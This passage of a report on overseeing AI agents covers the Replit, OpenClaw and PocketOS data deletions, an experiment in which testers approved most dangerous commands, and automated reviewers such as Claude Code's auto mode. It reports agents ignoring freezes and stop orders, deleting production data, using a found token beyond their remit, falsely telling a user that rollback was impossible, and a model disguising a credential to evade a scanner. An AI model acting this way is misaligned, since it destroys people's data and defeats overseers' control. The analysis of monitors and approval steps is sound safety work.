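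OpenAI makes a related argument for reviewing a whole sequence of actions. When a security scanner blocked one of its models, the model disguised a credential in stages until the scanner no longer detected it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. Its remedy was a monitor that follows the work as it happens and can pause the session for the user to examine, so the sequence can be reviewed before the work is finished. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity.

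Later review also gives investigators weeks to revise their conclusions, which an approval prompt does not. In July Anthropic attributed the PyPI incident mainly to the faulty test set-up and said that the agent had believed it was in a simulation. After several more weeks of replaying and altering the run, Anthropic concluded that the agent's reasoning had been biased and its behaviour reckless, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the agent believed.

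Checking afterwards is therefore the sensible choice for an agent that edits, for example, a company's internal handbook, if the software keeps every earlier version. Someone who finds a wrong paragraph can restore the old one in a minute. This fully undoes the mistake only if nobody has acted on it in the meantime, which is very likely for most paragraphs in a handbook.

None of the three publications met that condition. PyPI reversed the upload quickly, but the credentials had already left the scanner. OpenAI promptly closed its own pull request, but people who had seen the method still knew it. Shambaugh could not take down the post about him, and removing it would not have changed what people had already read. Faster detection would have reduced the number of readers or victims in each case, but it would not have made the reversal complete.

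Reviewers also have to search the right transcripts. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access as well. In August it found a fourth break-in among them, which had affected organisations in January, about seven months earlier. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used software to select 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found no other cases as severe.

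An action that cannot be reversed is not always worth holding for review. OpenAI's model gave away a training trick in a contest where sharing results is customary, and other people built a series of records on it. If the model had posted customer data, the outcome would have been far worse, even if OpenAI had closed the pull request just as quickly. This is partly why a rule for choosing which actions to hold has to consider how bad the damage could be as well as whether anyone can undo it.

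## Deleted data: instructions to ask first and stop commands that came too late

Between July 2025 and April 2026, three people lost data when AI agents acted against their instructions. Jason Lemkin had declared a freeze on his project, Summer Yue had asked for suggestions only, and Jer Crane's company had put safety rules in its project settings. The instructions were meant to make destructive actions wait for approval, but nothing in the software enforced them.

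### The freeze

Lemkin, a software investor, runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app with the agent on Replit, a website that writes and hosts software from a user's descriptions. According to SaaStr, the agent ran database queries that came back empty, then issued commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software.

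The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent. Lemkin had repeated them many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and SFist (2025) quotes another instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr has since concluded that it was impossible to enforce a real freeze on Replit. The agent also had direct access to the database, so it didn't have to look for a password. Lemkin had not realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

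Afterwards the agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. But *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which reposts an interview with Replit's chief executive, credits Replit with the recovery. SaaStr confirms that the data was recovered but doesn't say who ran the rollback.

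The loss could have become permanent if the user had relied on the agent's word. Neon, whose database service Replit's apps used, typically keeps a history of changes for up to seven days and can restore a database to any moment in that period. Anyone repairing an agent's mistake should therefore ask the provider rather than the agent about recovery options.

### Three orders to stop

Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. Tom's Hardware reports that hers ran on a Mac mini and was archiving old email from some of her accounts. In February 2026 she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

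The arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. According to Yue's explanation of the failure, which Willison reproduces, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once. The summary left out her instruction, but the agent still had access to her mail.

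A screenshot shows that Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Tom's Hardware counts only two of these three orders to stop. Meanwhile the agent issued a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep, and another to continue until all the old mail was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host". None of these accounts establishes how much mail she lost or whether she recovered it.

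Yue owned the inbox and controlled the computer, so she clearly had the right to stop the agent, but she lacked the technical means to do it from her phone. OpenClaw did recognise some stop phrases in software, without leaving the decision to the model, but apparently not the ones she used. A test version numbered for the day after her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase must still be the entire message. "Stop don't do anything" is not among the examples in the notes, so it might fail again. A person watching her mail disappear should have a stop button so that she does not have to guess the right wording.

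OpenClaw could also check commands before running them. Its *Changelog* (2026) from the same week mentions a list of permitted commands and a requirement for explicit approval for disguised commands. It is unclear whether Yue had set up such a list. If she had permitted the whole mail program, the list would probably not have helped, because a program that searches an inbox can often delete emails too.

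### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes an incident on Friday, 24 April 2026. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting provider Railway. It searched for an API token, which is a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single request that deleted the production database, which held the live data, in nine seconds.

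Crane had expected the written rules in Cursor's system prompt (the instructions that the model receives with every task) and in PocketOS's project settings to prevent this. He also believed that the token, which he had created to add and remove web domains, could do nothing else. The rule that the agent later quoted prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. The agent deleted the volume without using Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so even a program that strictly enforced the rule would have allowed the request.

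Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a model asked about its past behaviour writes a plausible answer that may not match the actual cause.

Railway disputes parts of Crane's account. Crane wrote that every token was effectively all-powerful. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that this token could reach everything in the account but says that narrower ones existed, and concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists mostly restrict where a program can act, for example to one project or environment. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent out of production, but one made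 for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data. Crane's demand for limits on each type of operation therefore seems reasonable to me as a design requirement.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion removed both, and he had to restore a three-month-old copy. He spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps offsite backups for disasters, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in its interface. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, but too late to help the rental firms that Saturday.

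### Why an instruction does not hold an action back

The program that runs the model, called a harness, sends the model the conversation so far, carries out the command it writes next, and adds the result to the conversation. An instruction such as "ask me first" is part of the text sent to the model and makes it less likely to write some commands. Unless someone has added a separate check, the harness carries out each command without comparing it with the instruction.

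*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 and lost it from its working context in 28, with some overlap. These counts don't show how often agents follow instructions, because people publish complaints when something goes wrong. The two failures need different fixes. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it couldn't follow one that compaction had removed. A harness could copy the instruction back in after every compaction, which would probably have helped Yue, but a model could still ignore it.

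Instructions also work often enough for people to trust them. Yue had sensibly tried hers on a small inbox first, but that test could not have revealed the fault because the conversation never grew long enough for compaction to remove the instruction.

Blocking dangerous commands by name gives limited protection. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter checked a command's wording but not its effect. If such a filter blocks the usual deletion command, the agent can still delete the file with a line of Python. In 77 reports, agents could use the command line to get around limits on their built-in file tools. Similarly, Railway's dashboard delayed volume deletions for 48 hours, but its API, which the PocketOS agent used, deleted the volume immediately.

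Even a technical barrier can have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case involving Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message but then ran more commands. A Cursor employee later admitted that there was a critical bug in how the software enforced the mode.

### An approval step that the agent cannot skip

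An enforced approval step takes the power to act away from the agent and gives it to a separate program. For the PocketOS deletion, it could work like this:

1. The agent files a proposal to delete a volume, giving the volume's identifier and its reason. It has no token, so it cannot carry out the deletion itself.
2. A separate process holds the token on a machine or account that the agent cannot read. It looks up the volume and adds the facts to the request, for example that the volume belongs to production and that a live service is using it.
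3. A person approves or refuses this exact operation on this exact volume. She answers through a login or device that the agent cannot use.
4. Before acting, the process compares the operation with the approved request. If the agent has changed the identifier or added a second volume, the approval is void and the agent must ask again.
5. If nobody answers within the time limit, the process refuses the request.
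6. The process carries out the approved operation once and records the request, the decision and the result in a log that the agent cannot edit.

The lookup matters because the agent in this case was wrong about the target. A reviewer who saw only the agent's description, a request to delete a staging volume, might reasonably have approved it. The process should also repeat the lookup just before execution, since someone could start using the volume while the request is waiting. If the facts have changed, the reviewer's approval no longer applies.

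AWS describes a similar design for Step Functions, its service for running multi-step workflows. The workflow pauses and sends a one-time code to an approval application, which shows the reviewer the decision to be made. The application holds the credentials for resuming the workflow and sends back her answer. AWS also recommends recording when the reviewer received the request and when she responded. This design cannot ensure that reviewers read the requests, but a company could use those times to find reviewers who approve everything within seconds.

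As with merge credentials on GitHub, none of this helps if the agent can find another credential, such as the token in PocketOS's forgotten file. A company therefore has to search the agent's machine for credentials first and restrict or remove those it finds.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, would not achieve this, because an agent can type the name too. His other suggestions, a text message or an email, would work only if the agent cannot read the person's messages. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, questioned where anyone would type a confirmation, since APIs are made for programs to call. Companies use scripts that create and delete temporary storage all day, and a mandatory approval would stall them. The commenter proposed delaying the deletion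 and making it reversible, which lets the scripts keep running.

### A driver with a working brake

If nothing blocks an action, a person can still try to interrupt it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken nine seconds. Lemkin was away from his project and found the damage when he returned. Only Yue noticed what her agent was doing while it was still running.

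When an agent deletes items at a steady rate, the share that a person can save is

share saved = 1 − (time to notice + time to stop) / total time the deletion would take

Suppose Yue's agent had started at 6:00 and needed ten minutes to clear the inbox. If her message at 6:01 had worked, she would have saved 90% of the mail the agent was going to delete. Reaching the Mac mini and killing the processes by 6:05 would have saved half.

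The formula depends on the person watching. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and could take control at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. Uber required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

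The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
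| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has a clear line of sight but is looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Is still looking down |
| 1.0 | Continues towards the pedestrian | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Leaves autonomous mode | Steers left |

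She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. According to streaming service records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

The operator would have had enough time to stop if she had been watching. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 44 mph in about 22 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, she would have had to notice the pedestrian about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. The pedestrian had been in view for at least three seconds by then. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

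The employee in this case was watching television at work, and a conscientious one would probably have done better that night. But the NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and faults Uber for having no effective countermeasures. Uber had also removed a safeguard. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company originally put two people in each car and cut this to one in October 2017. It had a policy of spot-checking camera footage but could not produce records of any phone checks.

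Volvo had built in an automatic emergency brake that could have acted without the operator, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path with the brake on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the brake might have prevented fewer collisions in practice. Even so, it would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact, while the operator was still looking down.

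Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. It suppressed its own emergency braking for a second because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. In traffic, such a false block can injure people. After the crash, Uber worked around the conflict and made Volvo's brake available in autonomous mode. It also changed its own system to brake as hard as it was allowed to when a collision was unavoidable.

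An employee who watches an agent's log has an easier job than a driver in some respects, because looking away for five seconds won't kill anyone. But she may have less time to react. The operator in Tempe could have seen the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash, whereas the PocketOS agent sent its request without warning anyone.

### Separate copies and slower deletions

The companies' later fixes mostly made it harder to reach live data or easier to get it back. Replit's chief executive announced changes within 72 hours of Lemkin's incident. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that new apps would have separate development and production databases, with developers moving changes between them by hand. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through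 a copy. A developer can test structural changes on a temporary copy, and Replit applies them to the production database only after the developer approves.

This approval step is enforced, but it still depends on the person who approves. Replit warns that anyone who renames a table or column must confirm the rename when asked, or the data in it will be lost. A developer who clicks through the question without reading it can delete live data that the agent could not change. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to undo such mistakes by restoring production to an earlier point in time. Customers on its Core plan can go back seven days.

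Replit also added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a true freeze. If the developer leaves that mode to fix one small bug, the agent can also change other code.

A week after the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the company had extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and had also delayed the deletion of backups. With these changes, PocketOS would have had two days instead of nine seconds before its data was permanently deleted. The site would still have gone down, but Crane noticed within ten minutes and could have undone the deletion himself, without waiting for Railway to find out whether recovery was possible.

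A delay lets the reviewer discover a bad request after something stops working, which is much easier to notice than a wrong identifier in a prompt. For the same reason, a delay protects a busy database better than it protects an archive. The PocketOS agent deleted its volume on a Friday. If the volume had held old invoices that nobody opens at weekends, a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday, and the invoices would have been gone before anyone returned to work. Replit gives customers seven days to recover a production database they have removed, which covers the weekend.

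A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't stop an agent from logging into the database and deleting the rows one by one. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that addresses the equivalent problem for files. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, but the original files stay unchanged until the user accepts the result. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, and the user had to spot them before accepting. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. Zhong and colleagues tested their own system, and they didn't measure how often a user would catch the remaining damage.

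Railway says that its built-in agent also holds all destructive operations for the user to review. But in a post on Railway's forum, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo complained that he had asked this agent to analyse a connection error and it had deleted his database's volume, which held about 400 MB of production backups. The post is unverified, and the forum marks it as solved without a public reply. If it is accurate, either the review step failed or the customer approved a deletion without understanding that it would destroy his backups.

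## Permission prompts tested on 1,053 people

An approval step that an agent can't skip still depends on the person who answers it. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers answered permission requests from a coding agent. Anthropic hid one dangerous command among each tester's requests, and 910 testers approved it.

Anthropic reported the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking many users for permission. An automated reviewer called auto mode would judge the agent's actions instead. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

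### What the prompt shows

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about that kind of command. Users can also write allow rules in a settings file, such as one that lets every Python command run without a prompt.

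The program enforces the pause, so the agent can't forget it the way Yue's agent forgot her instruction. But the user often has little information for deciding whether to approve. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the bare command on a single line.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a line can hide. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes the leftovers of an earlier build and rebuilds the program. A separate file determines what "clean" deletes, and in one of the paper's two example projects it deletes the source code and its entire history. A user could read the prompt carefully and still approve it in both projects.

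### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

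Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Approval fatigue seems to explain only a small part of the result. If every tester had kept to the early refusal rate of 17%, about 179 of them would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved. Some of the decline from that rate may not be fatigue, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. A tester who approves everything within a second reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads, so the late swaps may have fallen more often on people who had never been reading. Shorter sessions would therefore help only a little. What the prompt shows may matter more, and other researchers have tested this with redesigned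 prompts.

The testers did much worse than the people in the visual search experiments, who missed about 30% of rare targets. Those people knew what they were looking for, while the testers had come to write code and nobody had told them that a prompt might be dangerous. Most employees who use an agent are in the same position as the testers. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, a reviewer with the testers' catch rate would stop one or two of the ten harmful ones.

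The 13.6% figure may not apply to people doing their own work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a bad command would have hurt nobody, as some of them may have assumed. People whose own files are at risk would probably check commands more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. How well the testers understood the commands is unclear too, because Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

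I suspect the low stakes mattered most and that people doing real work would catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match auto mode's 89%. Higher stakes alone seem unlikely to close that gap, at least for commands like those in the study. Anthropic sells auto mode and doesn't list the commands it tested, so outsiders can't judge whether they happened to suit it.

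### What a second reviewer adds

Many companies would respond to these results by using both a human reviewer and auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
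| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either one had been enough to stop a command, they would have stopped 943 between them. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The gain from a second reviewer depends on how that reviewer does with the actions that the first one missed:

combined catch rate = a + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the first reviewer's catch rate, and c is the second reviewer's catch rate on the harmful actions that the first one allowed. For the testers, c was 6 out of 116, or 5.2%. Using their overall catch rate of 13.6% for c would have been wrong, because that assumes the testers' errors were unrelated to auto mode's errors. It would have predicted about 16 extra catches instead of 6.

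If each tester's decision is independent, a shortfall from 16 to six would arise by chance less than one time in 100. More likely, some commands look harmless both to people and to a model. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few may also account for most of the misses.

Shared errors matter more when both reviewers are good. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful actions would together let 1% through if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed exactly the same ones. A company that multiplies the two miss rates could underestimate the share of harmful actions that get through by a factor of ten.

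The six extra catches would also take a lot of time. At the testers' rate, a person would catch one more dangerous command for every 176 dangerous commands the agent proposed. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that person would have to answer about 176,000 prompts for each extra catch, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds a prompt.

The testers never worked alongside auto mode, so these figures only approximate what would happen if a company combined human review with auto mode. Research on automation bias suggests that people might review commands even less carefully if they know software has already checked them. But they might examine each command properly if the software passed on only a handful of doubtful ones a week.

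The result also depends on who has the final word. If the testers had been able to overrule auto mode and had answered as they did in the study, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both refused would have been stopped. Claude Code has a limited version of this arrangement, because it returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A user who gets a prompt for that reason knows something unusual has happened and should catch more than the testers did, but Anthropic gives no catch rate for such prompts.

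A second reviewer would probably help more if it had different evidence from the first. Wu, Chen and colleagues built such a reviewer, Caper, which saves a snapshot of an isolated environment before running each command there. A model receives a short report of what the command did and decides whether to keep the result. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the snapshot.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no reviewer, 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. The auto mode figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product exactly, because the reviewer was another company's model and the agent was a third company's. The test also wasn't independent, since Wu and colleagues invented Caper. But when they replaced auto mode with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same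 models, harm fell to 6.9%, so the evidence the reviewer sees appears to matter a good deal. Caper can't take back anything that leaves the isolated environment, so it runs commands with the network switched off.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% in March 2026.

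Users may well be approving prompts without checking them, but the approval rate can't show this. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, Auto-review, approves 99.1% of the requests that reach it, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI counts this as a success because the reviewer rarely interferes with the agent's work. Users who refuse 3% of prompts might be refusing every dangerous command along with some harmless ones, or refusing at random. Distinguishing between these requires a test with known dangerous commands, so the experiment is far better evidence than the usage data.

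Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents one before starting work. The comparison is suggestive, but users can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach or want a smaller change. Users who have already approved a plan should also find most of the commands that carry it out acceptable. Still, the 39% shows that users are willing to say no to the agent. They are probably more willing when they have an opinion about what it proposes, which few people have about a line of shell code.

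Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that the prompts wear them down. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command that began with "python". So without an automated reviewer, many users would realistically have no review at all.

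*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey from outside the companies, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and automated ones. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit to careless approval, in which case the true figures would be higher.

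Knowing about the risks didn't make the developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often gave approval without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly, and the difference remained. A training session on dangerous commands therefore probably wouldn't change the 13.6% much.

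### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, the model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

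This comparison is much weaker than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers by Vorwerck (2026), describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because people do their more dangerous work in them.

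The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or how well the grading model agreed with human graders. The gap appeared at every level of severity, so the choice of cut-off is unlikely to explain it, but differences in flagging or errors in grading still could.

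A fairer test would randomly assign users to a mode and count harmful actions per 1,000 sessions. The experiment came closer to this because both reviewers judged the same commands.

### Harmless actions that auto mode blocks

A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100% in Anthropic's experiment. The published results don't include a false-block rate for the testers or for auto mode, so that rate has to come from other tests.

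Auto mode lets some actions through without review, including reading files and editing files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits with version control. A separate model reviews most of the rest. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

Anthropic measured both steps in March. On 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the quick check. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

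At these rates, auto mode would stop about eight of the ten harmful actions in the example of 1,000 and block four of the 990 harmless ones. The attentive reviewer stopped seven and blocked 20. A false block is also less disruptive in auto mode than a refusal from a colleague, because the agent receives the reason at once and usually finds another way to do the job.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading it to approve a command and makes hostile text less likely to reach it. The design partly addresses AWS's warning about untrusted content. Anthropic's replay of the PyPI case also supports withholding the agent's reasoning.

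In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, however, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not obviously agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The model has to guess what the user meant, so a user who does read the permission prompt has an advantage because she already knows.

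Two groups of outside researchers have tested auto mode's judgement. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear permitted scope, such as a clean-up that doesn't specify what to leave alone. The reviewing model checked 160 of the resulting actions. It allowed 70.3% of those that exceeded the permitted scope and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Another 93 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. With those included, auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file.

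Ji and colleagues chose hard cases and tested auto mode in April or earlier, so their figures don't measure its performance on ordinary work or in the current version. The figures do show that auto mode's performance depends heavily on what it has to judge. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, presumably the easiest kind to judge.

To measure false blocks, Wu, Chen and colleagues made a safe version of each of their 102 dangerous tasks, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode, again with the substitute model, blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe versions.

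| Test of auto mode | Harmful cases | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 11% of 1,053 commands allowed | Not reported |
| Anthropic's staff data | 17% of 52 actions allowed | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 70.3% of reviewed actions allowed | 31.9% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues, disguised tools | 62.7% of 102 tasks ended in harm | 3.9% |

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with people. A replication would be fairly cheap. It should have testers work on their own projects, include several kinds of dangerous command, and count the harmless commands that each reviewer refuses.

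### The remaining 11%

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent proposes six dangerous commands over a year, and each has an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material that it reads. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of its 720 attacks on three recent Claude models in auto mode succeeded. We can learn little about auto mode itself from this result, because even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

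Willison would like more independent confirmation. He imagines a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a second package, which steals data, before running the tests. The command would look like routine preparation, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could detect it. He would rather run agents without access to the data or tools that could cause harm. In his example, the malicious package might still run, but it would have no valuable data to steal.

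Limiting access also leaves less for a reviewer to judge. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files the agent can change and blocks its network access. Auto-review judges the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent then finds a safer way to continue in four cases and stops to ask the user in the other three. In a separate test on artificial cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of the actions that overstepped the user's request, a rate similar to that of auto mode in Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company also limits which websites its own agents can reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An agent can still ruin files it has permission to edit inside the sandbox, because Auto-review doesn't check those edits.

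Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It would notify Enterprise administrators before their organisations switched. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions started by scripts or configured for US health-privacy rules still began in Manual mode.

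Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. That advice could be right even though people in an experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An engineer who has decided to check a database migration knows the system, expects trouble and has perhaps five commands to read, whereas the testers had dozens of prompts and no reason to suspect any of them. But Anthropic didn't test anyone in the engineer's position, so the catch rate of careful review is unknown.

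Anthropic's settings let users combine auto mode with rules that block an action or force a prompt before auto mode considers it. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use such rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. With these restrictions, a person has fewer prompts to answer, provided that the company has decided in advance which actions should wait.

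## Experiments with clearer approval screens and rules set in advance

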